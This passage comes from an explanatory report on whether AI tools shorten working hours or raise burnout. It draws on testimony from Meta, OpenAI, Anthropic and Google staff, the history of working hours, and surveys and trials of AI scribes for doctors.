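Ye said the cycle can happen but gave Counts no record of targets rising at the company. Other reports support the link between output and expectations. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The AI productivity paradox* that some six-hour tasks now take less than one hour, and that executives say companies are using such gains to demand more output from the same employees. Higher expectations can also come first. The software company that He and colleagues studied set a target of doubling output before output increased.

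Ky Decker's resignation is a less straightforward example than it appeared in August, when Jacobs wrote that Decker had quit under ever higher productivity demands connected with AI. Three days after publishing the essay "Do I belong in tech anymore?" on 24 April 2026, Decker described it in a newsletter, *We're all really feeling it, huh?* (Ky, 2026), as being about quitting, human communication and the loss of an ideal. The newsletter blames burnout among technology workers largely on a venture capital-funded system "committed to infinite growth", and calls AI "just one part" of a web of social and political problems. A company under pressure to grow without limit would tend to turn any saving into output, but Decker's complaint is much broader than AI or productivity targets.

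Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for cases where good performance today raises tomorrow's target. An employee who expects this has a reason to keep quiet about time saved and enjoy it as leisure. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) uses a survey that separates active work from leisure during working hours. It found that AI increased the share of users' working hours spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about 31 minutes in a 40-hour week. It attributes this to employers often fixing output quotas or changing them slowly, which lets workers meet the quota sooner and rest. In these jobs the cycle stops, at least for a while, because higher capability does not lead to higher output.

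Half an hour a week is a small gain, and it is consistent with the Danish survey, in which most chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. The gain may also be temporary, because quotas do change, if slowly. Better monitoring could speed up those changes. Jiang and colleagues found evidence that AI lengthens the workday partly by helping employers monitor work. An employer that can see how much effort workers put in can tie pay more closely to effort, which gives workers less to gain from finishing early.

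### Set-up work, ambition and fear

Thompson, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the BBC that AI is unlikely to give employees more free time, partly because introducing it takes work. According to Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026), he said that even real savings would be "sucked up by the changes", by implementing them and making sure they worked.

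Sarthak Gupta, a data scientist at Amazon, used to spend eight to ten hours on a monthly report that now takes 45 minutes of checking and adding explanations. But while building the automation, Gupta was busier than before, because bringing in tools, verifying their output and connecting the steps added so much work. Business Insider interviewed Gupta and other technology workers, and *多位互联网大厂员工吐心声* (快科技, 2026) summarised the interviews in Chinese.

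This kind of set-up work should eventually save more time than it takes. Gupta saves between 7.25 and 9.25 hours on each report, so if the automation took 40 hours to build, a figure chosen only for illustration, Gupta would recover that time by the fifth or sixth report. Set-up work can absorb the savings permanently only if people have to keep rebuilding their systems, for example because new models or changes in the data make them obsolete every few months. Thompson expects "a bunch of frictions", according to MIT Sloan, but does not claim that AI makes everyone less productive.

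The other reason applies even when the AI works smoothly. According to 凤凰网, Thompson thinks people then refill the time they save, willingly or unwillingly. Some want to get more done, while others worry that they can't prove their worth to their employer unless their output keeps rising. "People assume that 20% less work means four-day weeks," Thompson said in an interview quoted by TechSpot. "But new work emerges." In the accountant's case, ten new tasks a week would use up a 20% saving.

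This is an expert's judgment, and none of the reports mentions data on how common each motive is. They also differ on the source of the claim about fear. Mein-MMO's *Tech companies say AI means less work* credits the Berkeley study with finding that employees refill their time because they think they must prove their value, whereas 凤凰网 attributes the point to Thompson. In the interview with Counts, Ye spoke of excitement and momentum and did not mention fear for jobs. Mein-MMO may have confused the two sources.

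Priyanka Devi Ramesh, a business intelligence engineer at Amazon, now writes documents in 15 to 20 minutes that used to take more than an hour. According to 快科技, the time saved usually goes to new tasks such as cleaning data and automating processes. Someone could take on this work because they enjoy making things run better, because a manager asked for it, or because they fear looking idle, and it is hard to tell from outside which motive applies.

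Colleagues who compete with each other may use the saved time to work, even if none of them wants to work more. Suppose two equally good employees are competing for one promotion, and AI saves each of them an hour a day. If both go home early, their chances stay even, but if only one does, the other can gain an advantage by producing more. Both therefore have a reason to work the extra hour, and once both do, their chances are even again but neither has the free time. They would be better off agreeing to leave early, but neither can be sure that the other will keep the agreement.

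### Who captures a productivity gain

When work takes less time, the gain can go to customers as lower prices or better products, to owners as profit, or to workers as higher pay or shorter hours. A commentary in Fortune argues that businesses cannot afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and cannot pass the difference on to customers, so they will fill any free time with new tasks.

That argument is incomplete, because an employee who finishes the same work in fewer hours for the same pay costs no more than before. Suppose the accountant earns $2,000 a week and completed 40 tasks a week before AI, so each task cost the firm $50 in wages. If the accountant now completes those 40 tasks in 32 hours for the same pay, each still costs $50, and the shorter week adds no cost beyond the price of the AI tool. But a rival whose accountants complete 50 tasks in 40 hours pays only $40 per task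 and can cut its prices. Once it does, the first firm has to accept lower profits, lose clients or return to a 40-hour week.

Competition can pass much of the gain on to customers. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues report in the abstract of their working paper that the link between AI exposure and long hours was stronger in competitive labour and product markets, where consumers or firms often capture the gains.

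The rival also needs clients for its extra ten tasks. If clients already have all the accounting they want, total work falls, and employers can cut either hours or jobs. Five accountants who work 32 hours a week supply the same 160 hours as four who work 40. An employer who keeps only four saves a salary, and those four are as busy as before.

The economist Dean Baker (2026) argues in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* that society would not have to accept job losses even if AI brought a massive surge in productivity, because people could work shorter weeks and fewer weeks a year. This is a good answer to the claim that mass unemployment is unavoidable, but it describes what a whole country could do. A single employer usually saves more by cutting jobs than by cutting hours at full pay.

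How much of the gain workers keep also depends on how easily they could find another job and how easily their employer could replace them. Jiang and colleagues found evidence that AI exposure lowers workers' "reservation utility", which is how well off they must be in a job to choose to stay. When workers have worse alternatives, an employer can ask for longer hours without losing them.

People who set their own workload have less need to bargain. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with that claim. Bosses may find it easier to keep a free hour because fewer people can give them work to fill it. Their tasks may also suit AI better, or they may overestimate the time it saves. Cawley adds that bosses now treat AI as an appraisal issue. Employees who expect to be asked about it have good reason to show more output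 instead of a free afternoon.

### Bosworth and the extra hour at Meta

At an internal Q&A at Meta in July 2026, an employee asked whether the gains from AI could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled programme that gave staff a few extra days off. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied, "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb." Stan (2026), in *Meta’s CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*, recounts the exchange from a Business Insider report based on three people who were on the call. In a summary line in *Meta chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth says AI productivity gains should now*, TechRadar described Bosworth as calling the employees "very dumb", but the quotation is about the question.

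Bosworth's main reason was that billions of people use Meta's products every day, and the company could use the extra time to make "even more and cooler stuff" for them. Bosworth also claimed to use a spare hour this way, and told the employee to ask their parents what they thought of requesting more days off at every chance as a "career strategy". Bosworth later apologised for coming down "too hard" and acknowledged that the question might have been tongue-in-cheek. According to TechRadar, Meta already gives its staff four weeks of holiday a year and two "choice days" to use whenever they want.

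The argument about users is somewhat persuasive because of Meta's size. A change that saved a billion people one second a day would save about 278,000 hours a day in total. Over two days, users would save about as much time as 70,000 employees would gain from one extra day off. If Meta's engineers can find many such improvements, a day of their work is worth far more to users than a day of leisure is to the engineers.

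An extra hour of engineering does not always produce a useful improvement. Erik Meijer, a former engineering director at Meta, doubts that Meta's users could absorb ten times as many new features, according to Daily AI News. If he is right, each new feature would be worth less than the one before, while employees who are already tired would probably value an extra day off more.

In his answer, Bosworth also does not explain what employees should receive for the extra output. If their pay stays the same, the gain goes to users and shareholders. The question came two months after Meta cut 8,000 jobs, in a year when it planned to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure. Employees who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs may put a spare hour into work out of fear, whatever they think of users' needs.

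OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks AI has not brought more leisure because people love working too much, TechRadar reports. This may be true of some people, including some of those Ye observed, who enjoyed using the tools. It does not fit the Meta employee who asked for days off, or Harto, who spoke of being expected to produce more, not of wanting to.

### Household appliances

People can lose the time they save even when they have no employer. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described how stoves, running water and electrical appliances made American housework less exhausting without giving housewives much more free time. An earlier study by the sociologist Joann Vanek found that women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

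Cowan's explanation resembles both task expansion and the cycle of rising expectations. Washing machines reduced the work on each load, but families came to expect clean clothes more often, so the number of loads grew. Housewives also took over work that other people had done. Families with a machine stopped sending their laundry out or paying someone to help with it, and housewives drove to the shops once cars allowed shops to stop delivering. Some inventions mainly saved the labour of other family members. With a stove that burned less wood, men chopped less, but women still had to cook.

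The comparison with AI has limits, because a housewife had no salary and no competitors who could undercut her. But it shows that standards can rise without a manager raising them. Ye saw something similar at a company that did not order anyone to use AI.

American women did eventually spend less time on housework. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that this was the main reason women gained between four and eight hours of leisure a week from 1965 to 2003. In those decades many more women took paid jobs, families had fewer children and men did more of the housework. Appliances helped, but the gain in leisure came decades after they arrived.

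### Keynes and the long fall in working hours

In the 1930 essay that contains the forecast of a 15-hour week, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. Income per person in Britain and the United States has already grown by an amount within that range. Output per hour in American business has roughly quadrupled since 1950, when the average week was 38 hours. On average, an American could therefore produce a 1950 week's output in about

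38 / 4 = 9.5 hours.

The average American week is still 34 hours, so nearly all of the productivity gain since 1950 has gone into producing and consuming more. Keynes foresaw part of the reason in his 1930 essay. He distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to feel superior to others, which may be insatiable. People also buy things that did not exist in 1930, such as modern medical treatment, and many would not give these up for a shorter week.

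Keynes was nevertheless extending a real trend. In 1870, full-time workers in many industrial countries worked around 3,000 hours a year, about 60 hours a week for 50 weeks. Annual hours in Germany have fallen from almost 3,300 in 1870 to fewer than 1,400 today, according to estimates by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns and later official statistics. The *Fortune* commentary's claim that every major technological shift has increased workloads is therefore wrong if workload means hours per person. It fits the early Industrial Revolution better, because working hours in Britain probably rose between 1760 and 1830.

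Higher pay explains part of the later fall in working hours. When hourly pay rises, each hour off costs more in lost earnings, which encourages people to work more. But people can also earn the same income in less time and afford more leisure. Over the long run, this second effect has usually been slightly stronger.

Laws and collective bargaining also shortened hours, although economic historians disagree about how much. Britain limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours in 1847. Many countries adopted the eight-hour day after the First World War. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made employers pay many workers one and a half times their normal rate for overtime, which from 1940 meant hours beyond 40 a week. A limit that covers a whole industry changes the accountant's situation, because a rival can no longer lower its costs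 by making its staff work longer. It also stops the two employees who want the same promotion from competing by working longer hours, provided they don't work secretly at home.

Countries with similar technology have since made different choices about working hours. Americans now work about 1,800 hours a year and Germans about 1,340, although German output per hour is not far below the American level. Some of the difference comes from part-time work, and economists disagree about the effects of taxes and trade unions. But German workers have also received part of their productivity gains as longer holidays and shorter weeks.

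### When productivity has bought leisure

Higher productivity has most clearly led to more leisure when it also raised hourly pay, so that workers could afford to work less. Requiring employers to pay extra for long hours also helped reduce hours, as did laws or agreements that bound their competitors too. In a single workplace, hours can fall without any of these conditions if the amount of work is limited and the employer does not cut staff in response.

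Many office workers who use AI do not meet these conditions. An employer pays nothing extra when a salaried professional without overtime pay spends the evening working with AI. Companies adopt AI individually, and their rivals may use the same savings to lower prices or develop new products. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no increase in earnings from chatbots in Danish records, so those workers did not yet have higher pay with which to afford shorter hours.

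## Working hours inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

Employees of AI companies who spoke to the BBC for its August investigation described working long weeks, even though they use AI tools every day. If the tools shortened the working week on their own, these employees should be among the first to benefit. But their jobs also differ from most office jobs in ways that have little to do with the tools.

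### What employees told the BBC

The table combines the accounts that TechSpot, 凤凰网 and Allwork.Space took from the BBC's report. Only Amin Shali, a former Google engineer, spoke under his own name.

| Company | Who spoke | Period described | Working time | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A former technical employee | Until they left in 2025 | At least 70 hours in most weeks | None |
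| OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed sources | Unclear | More than 90 hours a week in some sprints | None |
| Meta | One current and one former employee | 2026 | Late nights and weekends | Declined to comment |
| Google | Amin Shali | Until he left in May 2026 | Nights spent fixing failures | Declined to comment |

The former OpenAI employee had previously worked much shorter hours at other technology companies, according to 凤凰网. At OpenAI, they went in at weekends to catch up or to "make sure things aren't broken". They also described "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews, after which colleagues could suddenly lose their jobs. Such reviews give people a reason to work long hours regardless of the tools they have.

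The employee said OpenAI had not tried a four-day week, and several outlets contrasted this with OpenAI's advice that other companies try one. The employee left in 2025 and OpenAI gave the advice in 2026, so the account doesn't cover anything OpenAI did after giving it.

The 90-hour figure applies to sprints, which sources at OpenAI and Anthropic said could last several weeks. Ninety hours spread over seven days is nearly 13 hours a day, which leaves about three hours for everything else after eight hours of sleep. The effect of sprints on average weekly hours over a year depends on how often they happen, which is unclear. If someone who normally works 55 hours a week spent 12 of 48 working weeks at 90 hours, their average would be about 64.

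The former OpenAI employee worked 70 hours in most weeks, which could be harder to recover from than an occasional sprint. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) similarly distinguishes a burst of work from a regular "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours.

The sprints are the only part of the testimony that these outlets connect with Anthropic. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* adds that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that such gains "have also brought higher expectations". The article quotes no Anthropic employee saying that expectations have risen, though they may have.

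At Meta, the two employees said managers had moved people to AI projects without warning, which staff called being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," the former employee said. People on the new teams often worked late into the night and at weekends, and felt on call even when they were off. They were building AI systems for software engineering and other jobs, and infrastructure to measure how well models can do what people do. The work seemed endless to the former employee. Both said Meta had recently softened its approach, but it had already moved many people by then. Andersen attributes the account to "several" Meta employees, which overstates its support.

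Shali said Google had shifted processors and memory to AI projects, and internal engineering systems then failed more often. He said engineers often had to work through the night to fix the problems, which is a different complaint from long hours on an AI team. His sleep and health improved after he left, as one would expect when someone stops working at night, whatever the reason for the night work.

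A handful of interviews cannot establish typical hours at companies that together employ hundreds of thousands of people. At least three of the interviewees had left the company they described, and people who leave are more likely to have found the work unbearable than those who stay. The companies gave the BBC no figures to compare with these accounts.

### The race to build AI

In October 2025, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported similar hours in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*. They wrote that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. JL (2025), in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks*, reproduces the report at greater length. Many of these researchers and executives worked most intensely when they were working on models or new products. A fairly small group worked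 the longest hours. They were improving the core models or building new capabilities into products, and they often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home.

This pattern suggests that competition was the main cause of the long hours. If AI tools were the main cause, the long hours should have been spread more evenly among their users, although the researchers closest to the models may also have used the tools most. The reasons the researchers gave were more about rivals and ideas than tools. Madhavi Sewak of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, described "a competition against time" in which nobody wants to leave an idea unexplored. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who studies how AI models work, wanted to improve the understanding of models faster than the models changed.

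Many of the researchers said they worked these hours by choice, even though the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. Their experience differed from that of the Meta employees who felt unable to refuse a transfer. The researchers were also unusually well paid. According to JL, some had become multimillionaires, while companies were offering multimillion-dollar packages to hire each other's staff. An employer that pays this much for one person's work has a strong reason to want as much of it as possible.

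Some leaders had also openly encouraged long weeks. In February 2025, Google's cofounder Sergey Brin told employees working on the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025), which linked such schedules partly to competition with China. InternetUA reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spoken publicly about working 90-hour weeks. Ambitious employees may take such statements from leaders as a standard, even if nobody sets a minimum.

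Aparna Chennapragada, Microsoft's chief product officer for AI experiences, gave the *Journal* a different view, encouraging employees to use AI to manage enormous workloads. She said of round-the-clock work, "That 24/7 is not you. It should be your AI." She had built tools to speed up her own work, including a browser extension that prompts her to consider how she could use AI for whatever she is doing. Yet she described a "second shift" of extra responsibility that nobody had imposed on her. Microsoft sells AI tools, so her advice serves the company's interest, but the same tools can help people cope with a workload that has other causes.

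The dates also make it unlikely that AI agents were the original cause of the long hours. At Anthropic, agents' working time did not exceed employees' until March 2026, months after the *Journal* described 80-to-100-hour weeks at the large laboratories. The more recent figure of over 90 hours in sprints is not evidence that hours rose as the tools improved. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people and nobody measured the same teams in both years.

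The former OpenAI employee moved to an AI startup, where they work 50 to 60 hours a week outside sprints and have a better balance between work and private life. They presumably had AI tools in both jobs, so the employer, the role or the pressure to release products probably explains much of the difference. But 50 to 60 hours is still a long week, and the startup is also building AI in a competitive market.

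### Layoffs and reassignment at Meta

In May 2026, Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce, some 8,000 people, and reassigned another 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). About one in ten of the employees who kept their jobs therefore had to change roles.

Both measures leave more work for the people who remain on the old teams. In a 2026 issue of *The Pulse*, Orosz (2026) writes that product and infrastructure teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to data labelling, which means preparing the examples used to train AI models. Some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled to cope with their workloads. If a team's total work stays the same, a 30% cut leaves each remaining person with

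1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

times as much as before, or 43% more. A 40% cut leaves them with 67% more. AI could offset this only if it reduced the time per task by the same percentage as the cut, including the time spent checking its output. Some of the engineers who left also took knowledge with them that their colleagues needed, which could make the remaining tasks slower.

Meta's leaders had hoped AI would make up for even larger cuts. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation that draws on internal documents, describes a January 2026 plan called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would oversee it. Executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%, which would leave each remaining person responsible for two and a half times as much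 work.

Meta planned layoffs in two waves, in May and November. Hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg limited the layoffs to 10% of staff, and Meta stopped planning for the second. By then many employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not producing the gains executives had hoped for.

At Meta, AI may have added to workloads because managers expected it to save more time than it did. At the company in the Berkeley study, by contrast, employees took on extra tasks because they found the tools so useful. It is easier for an employer to move people back to a team it cut too early than to undo extra work that employees took on voluntarily.

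Expected savings from AI were probably not Meta's only reason for the cuts. The Straits Times also connects them with the cost of AI infrastructure, so some people may have lost their jobs to help pay for data centres rather than because software could replace them. Meta had also cut about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, long before it could have expected agents to take over so much work. When it eliminated 600 positions in its AI division in October 2025, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He also presented heavier individual workloads as a benefit, writing in the memo quoted by PYMNTS that "each person will be more load-bearing and have more scope and impact".

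The employees who moved to AI work complained about more than long hours. Some called their new tasks "mind-numbing" or objected to training systems that might automate their own jobs. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that staff called the 6,500-person unit "the gulag". Even Bosworth, the technology chief who dismissed the request for extra days off, called the reorganisation "atrocious".

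Monotonous work can wear people down even if they go home on time. In the job demands-resources model, control over one's work and the chance to use one's skills are resources, and the transferred engineers lost both. They may also have lost support from managers, since the unit had up to 50 employees for each manager, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026). At that ratio, a manager who spent an entire 40-hour week on individual conversations would have 48 minutes for each person.

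Zuckerberg addressed some of these complaints in a June memo to staff. He admitted mistakes, promised as much stability as possible and said Meta did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026. He also said Meta would try to find new roles for people it had reassigned to train AI models, and would reduce the number of employees per manager where that number had grown. He defended the transfers by saying they let the company shrink teams while keeping the option of moving some people back. In September, Meta asked some employees in the Applied AI unit to return to management, according to *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026).

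The memo came two months before the BBC's report, so the Meta employees' accounts may partly describe conditions the company had already begun to change. Meta could also respond to much of the discontent by changing teams and managers, without withdrawing any AI tools, which is relevant to what caused the discontent.

### How much is due to using AI tools

Once competition and reorganisation are accounted for, the testimony contains little direct evidence about the effects of using AI. Shali also blamed big employers' reliance on AI tools for "a bad culture with excess pressure on engineers". TechSpot reports that the tools have not reduced the amount of work companies expect from employees, and that in many cases companies ask for more. Both accounts fit the cycle of rising expectations that Ye described. But neither comes with a comparison of the same team before and after it received the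 tools, or of teams with and without them.

The causes are also connected. Competition encouraged Meta to spend heavily on AI, which added to the pressure for layoffs. According to Shali, AI projects at Google took computing resources from other teams, so engineers who were not building AI lost sleep too. After layoffs, AI tools can lead managers to expect more work from the remaining employees. An employee who has lost three colleagues, has a launch in two weeks and supervises several agents may not know which of these is the reason they are working on a Saturday.

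The layoffs at Meta may be more relevant than the sprints to people who work outside AI companies. Any employer can cut a team because it expects AI to save time, and the people who remain will have more work if AI saves less time than expected.

Records of working time could help separate the causes. If competition is responsible, hours should rise before a release and fall after it, mainly among the people working on that product. If layoffs are responsible, hours should jump in teams that lost people, including those that build no AI. If the tools are responsible, hours should rise when a team gets better agents, even if it has no release coming up and has lost nobody. Anthropic's data on its agents cannot distinguish these causes because it is based on an assumed 40-hour week for every employee, so even a 90-hour sprint would not show up.

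## Whether AI use raises or lowers burnout

Surveys have linked AI use at work to both more and less burnout. The best evidence comes from medicine, where two randomised trials found that doctors were less exhausted when AI drafted their notes. That benefit may not extend to other uses of AI. These tools take over a task that many doctors dislike, whereas employees in the Berkeley study often used AI to take on more work.

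### How researchers measure burnout

The most widely used burnout questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, has 22 statements about work. People rate how often each one applies to them, from never to every day. Researchers calculate separate scores for emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people served and a sense of accomplishment. To turn these scores into a share of people who are "burned out", they have to choose cut-offs and decide how many of the three scores must pass them. In 2018, Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of burnout among doctors, most of which used some version of the inventory. They counted at least 142 definitions of burnout, and the reported share of doctors with burnout ranged from 0% to 80.5%.

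Some studies use a single question instead. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) asked American clinicians to choose one of five answers, the third being that they were beginning to burn out and had at least one symptom. Before the clinicians started using an AI tool, about 52% chose that answer or a worse one, but only about 18% chose one of the two worst. The reported burnout rate therefore depends on which answers are counted as burnout. Earlier researchers had checked the question against the exhaustion part of the Maslach inventory, so it probably reveals less about detachment or reduced effectiveness.

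*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies of AI tools in health care, none of which used the full Maslach inventory. Several used the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, which covers exhaustion, disengagement from other people, and how rewarding the work is.

Company surveys can define burnout much more loosely. UKG's *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce* (2025) reports that 76% of frontline workers feel burned out, a term UKG explained to them as experiencing "chronic workplace stress". In the WHO definition, chronic stress is the cause of burnout. Someone who has been under stress for months but still cares about the job and does it well could therefore agree with UKG's statement without being burned out in the WHO's sense.

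### Surveys that disagree

TweakTown's *Research indicates heavy AI users are burning out at work* covers research by Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Upwork found burnout levels 88% higher among heavy AI users, who were also twice as likely to quit. TweakTown does not give the underlying shares, so the gap in percentage points is unclear. An 88% higher rate would be about 38% if 20% of other workers were burned out, and about 85% if 45% were. Upwork also found that freelancers had a better relationship with AI, a finding that favors its business because it earns money when businesses hire freelancers.

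The surveys of autumn 2026 cover workload more than burnout. Human Resources Director's *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?* (2026) describes a September report by Korn Ferry, a consultancy that advises companies on redesigning jobs. In the survey, 52% of employees said AI tools had increased the number of tasks expected of them, and 44% felt stretched beyond their capabilities. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor a burnout figure. The answers fit the cycle of rising expectations that Ye described.

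Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, reported a more positive result. In its survey of 2,150 AI users at large companies in seven countries, 62% thought their "stress or burnout risk" had decreased since they began using AI (Workday, 2026). The survey, conducted in March and April 2026, included only current AI users, so it left out people who had tried the tools, found them stressful and stopped. The question also combines stress and burnout, although stress can fall while burnout stays the same, and it relies on people remembering how they felt before they used AI.

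The most prominent evidence reported in August 2026 that linked AI use to less burnout was UKG's survey of 8,200 frontline workers in ten countries. Frontline workers must be physically present to do their jobs, such as nurses, shop assistants and factory workers. Davison (2026) reported on 5 August, in *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out*, that 41% of those who used AI were burned out, compared with 54% of those who did not. UKG had already published these findings in October 2025, in *Frontline workers who use AI the most are burned out the least* (2025), and the interviews took place from May to July of that year.

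UKG's burnout figures also do not fit together. AI users made up 38% of the sample, so the overall share should be

0.38 × 41% + 0.62 × 54% ≈ 49%,

but the same report puts it at 76%. No mix of the two groups could produce more than 54%. UKG must have used a different question or cut-off for the comparison, and the report does not explain which.

Across countries, however, burnout tends to be higher where AI use is higher. India had both the highest AI use, at 84%, and the highest burnout, at 85%. France had AI use of 28% and the lowest burnout, at 61%. The correlation between AI use and burnout across all ten countries is about 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pay, working hours and attitudes to surveys also differ between countries, so these figures do not show that AI causes burnout in India, but people can easily use the same data set to support opposite headlines. UKG sells scheduling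 and payroll software with AI features, and its report recommends such software to support frontline workers.

*KI skal være til hjelp, men kan gjøre oss stresset og utbrent* ("AI is supposed to help, but can make us stressed and burned out"; Eriksen, November 2026), an article on the Norwegian site forskning.no, describes a Chinese study. About half of 480 people who used AI daily at work felt exhausted by it because they constantly had to check facts or rephrase their requests. Søren Hauberg, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, found this plausible and compared reading AI's answers to sitting next to a philosopher at dinner who uses grand words but never says anything concrete.

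The Chinese study supports the idea that checking work is tiring. It is weaker evidence that AI raises burnout overall, because everyone in it used AI every day. Someone can find a chatbot exhausting and still be less exhausted than when they did the same work by hand.

### How selection can produce either result

AI users and non-users can differ in burnout even if AI has no effect on it. Suppose half of a company's employees have demanding jobs, in which 60% are burned out, and the other half have easier jobs, in which 30% are. If 70% of the people in demanding jobs use AI but only 30% of the others do, 51% of AI users and 39% of non-users will be burned out. The gap exists only because AI users are more likely to have demanding jobs.

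If people in the easier jobs are the ones who take up AI, the figures reverse, and 39% of users are burned out compared with 51% of non-users. That 12-percentage-point gap is almost as large as the one UKG found. It could arise if employers that give frontline staff AI tools also tend to have better schedules, more staff or more money for training. In UKG's survey, just over half of workers said their employer was preparing them properly for AI, and such employers may be better to work for in other ways.

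*Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026), an opinion article by Jennifer Jordan in The Straits Times, cites a Telus Health survey of 1,000 workers in Singapore. People whose employers discouraged AI scored more than 11 points lower on mental health than people whose employers promoted it. Jordan suggests that companies that restrict AI may have more restrictive cultures in general and that those cultures affect how employees feel, but does not conclude that restricting AI harms mental health.

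Burnout can also influence who uses AI. Exhausted employees might turn to a chatbot to get through the day, which would make heavy users look more burned out. Others might be too tired to learn a new tool, which would make non-users look more burned out. A one-time survey cannot separate these effects from an effect of AI on burnout.

Following the same people for years removes some of the problem, because researchers can check whether their health changes when AI arrives in their occupation. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) did this with an annual German survey in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no detectable harm to mental health. When they instead measured exposure by workers' own reports, they found slightly lower satisfaction with life and work. Their data end in 2020,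 before ChatGPT, and cover general mental health and satisfaction, not burnout. The findings are therefore reassuring about older kinds of AI, but they don't show whether supervising agents all day raises or lowers burnout.

### AI systems that write doctors' notes

American doctors spend more than half of their working day on electronic health records, according to research that Olson and colleagues cite, and often finish their notes in the evening. An ambient AI scribe takes over part of this work. With the patient's consent, it records the conversation and drafts a note in the standard medical format, which the doctor reads and edits. In some products, the doctor can select a sentence in the draft to see the part of the conversation it came from.

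Most of the early studies were pilots in which clinicians answered questions before they got an AI scribe and again some weeks later. Olson and colleagues studied six American health systems in 2024 and followed up after 30 days. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout* describes a larger pilot there. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, published in 2026, covers a pilot in a single medical group.

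The journal *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials in 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

The other trial, at the University of Wisconsin, had 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Two of its researchers describe the design in slides entitled *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). Everyone eventually got the scribe, but they started in random order, so the researchers could compare people who had started with people who were still waiting. The hospital and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the trial, and the scribe's maker,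 Abridge, contributed no money.

| Study | Comparison | Clinicians | Change in exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Random assignment, two months | 238 | Exhaustion lower by 0.32 (DAX Copilot) and 0.23 (Nabla) on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| Afshar and Baumann | Random starting order, 24 weeks | 66 | Burnout score lower by 0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Olson and colleagues | Before and after, 30 days | 186 | Share burned out fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |
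| Mass General Brigham | Before and after, 42 days | About 260 | Share burned out fell by 21.2 percentage points |
| *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* | Before and after a pilot | Up to 79 | No significant change |

The pilots' large falls in burnout probably overstate the benefit. At Mass General Brigham, only about 30% of the 873 users answered the survey at 42 days. If burnout fell by 21.2 points among respondents and did not change among the rest, the fall across all users would be about 6 points. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note taking technology* (2025) reports that the researchers thought the results probably reflected more enthusiastic users.

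Olson and colleagues' study has similar weaknesses. The participants were volunteers, the survey was not anonymous, and 179 of the original 451 did not complete both questionnaires. Abridge sent out the surveys at five of the six health systems, and at least some of the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". Independent researchers analysed the answers, but without a control group they could not tell whether burnout would have fallen anyway. People may volunteer for a scribe when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would feel better a month later even without one.

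A fall of 13 percentage points also sounds larger than the change in people's answers. The average burnout score fell by 0.47 on a ten-point scale, or roughly a fifth of a step on the original five-step question. The average would fall by the same amount if one clinician in five moved down one step and nobody else changed. Many clinicians scored close to the cut-off, so a small improvement was enough to take them out of the "burned out" group.

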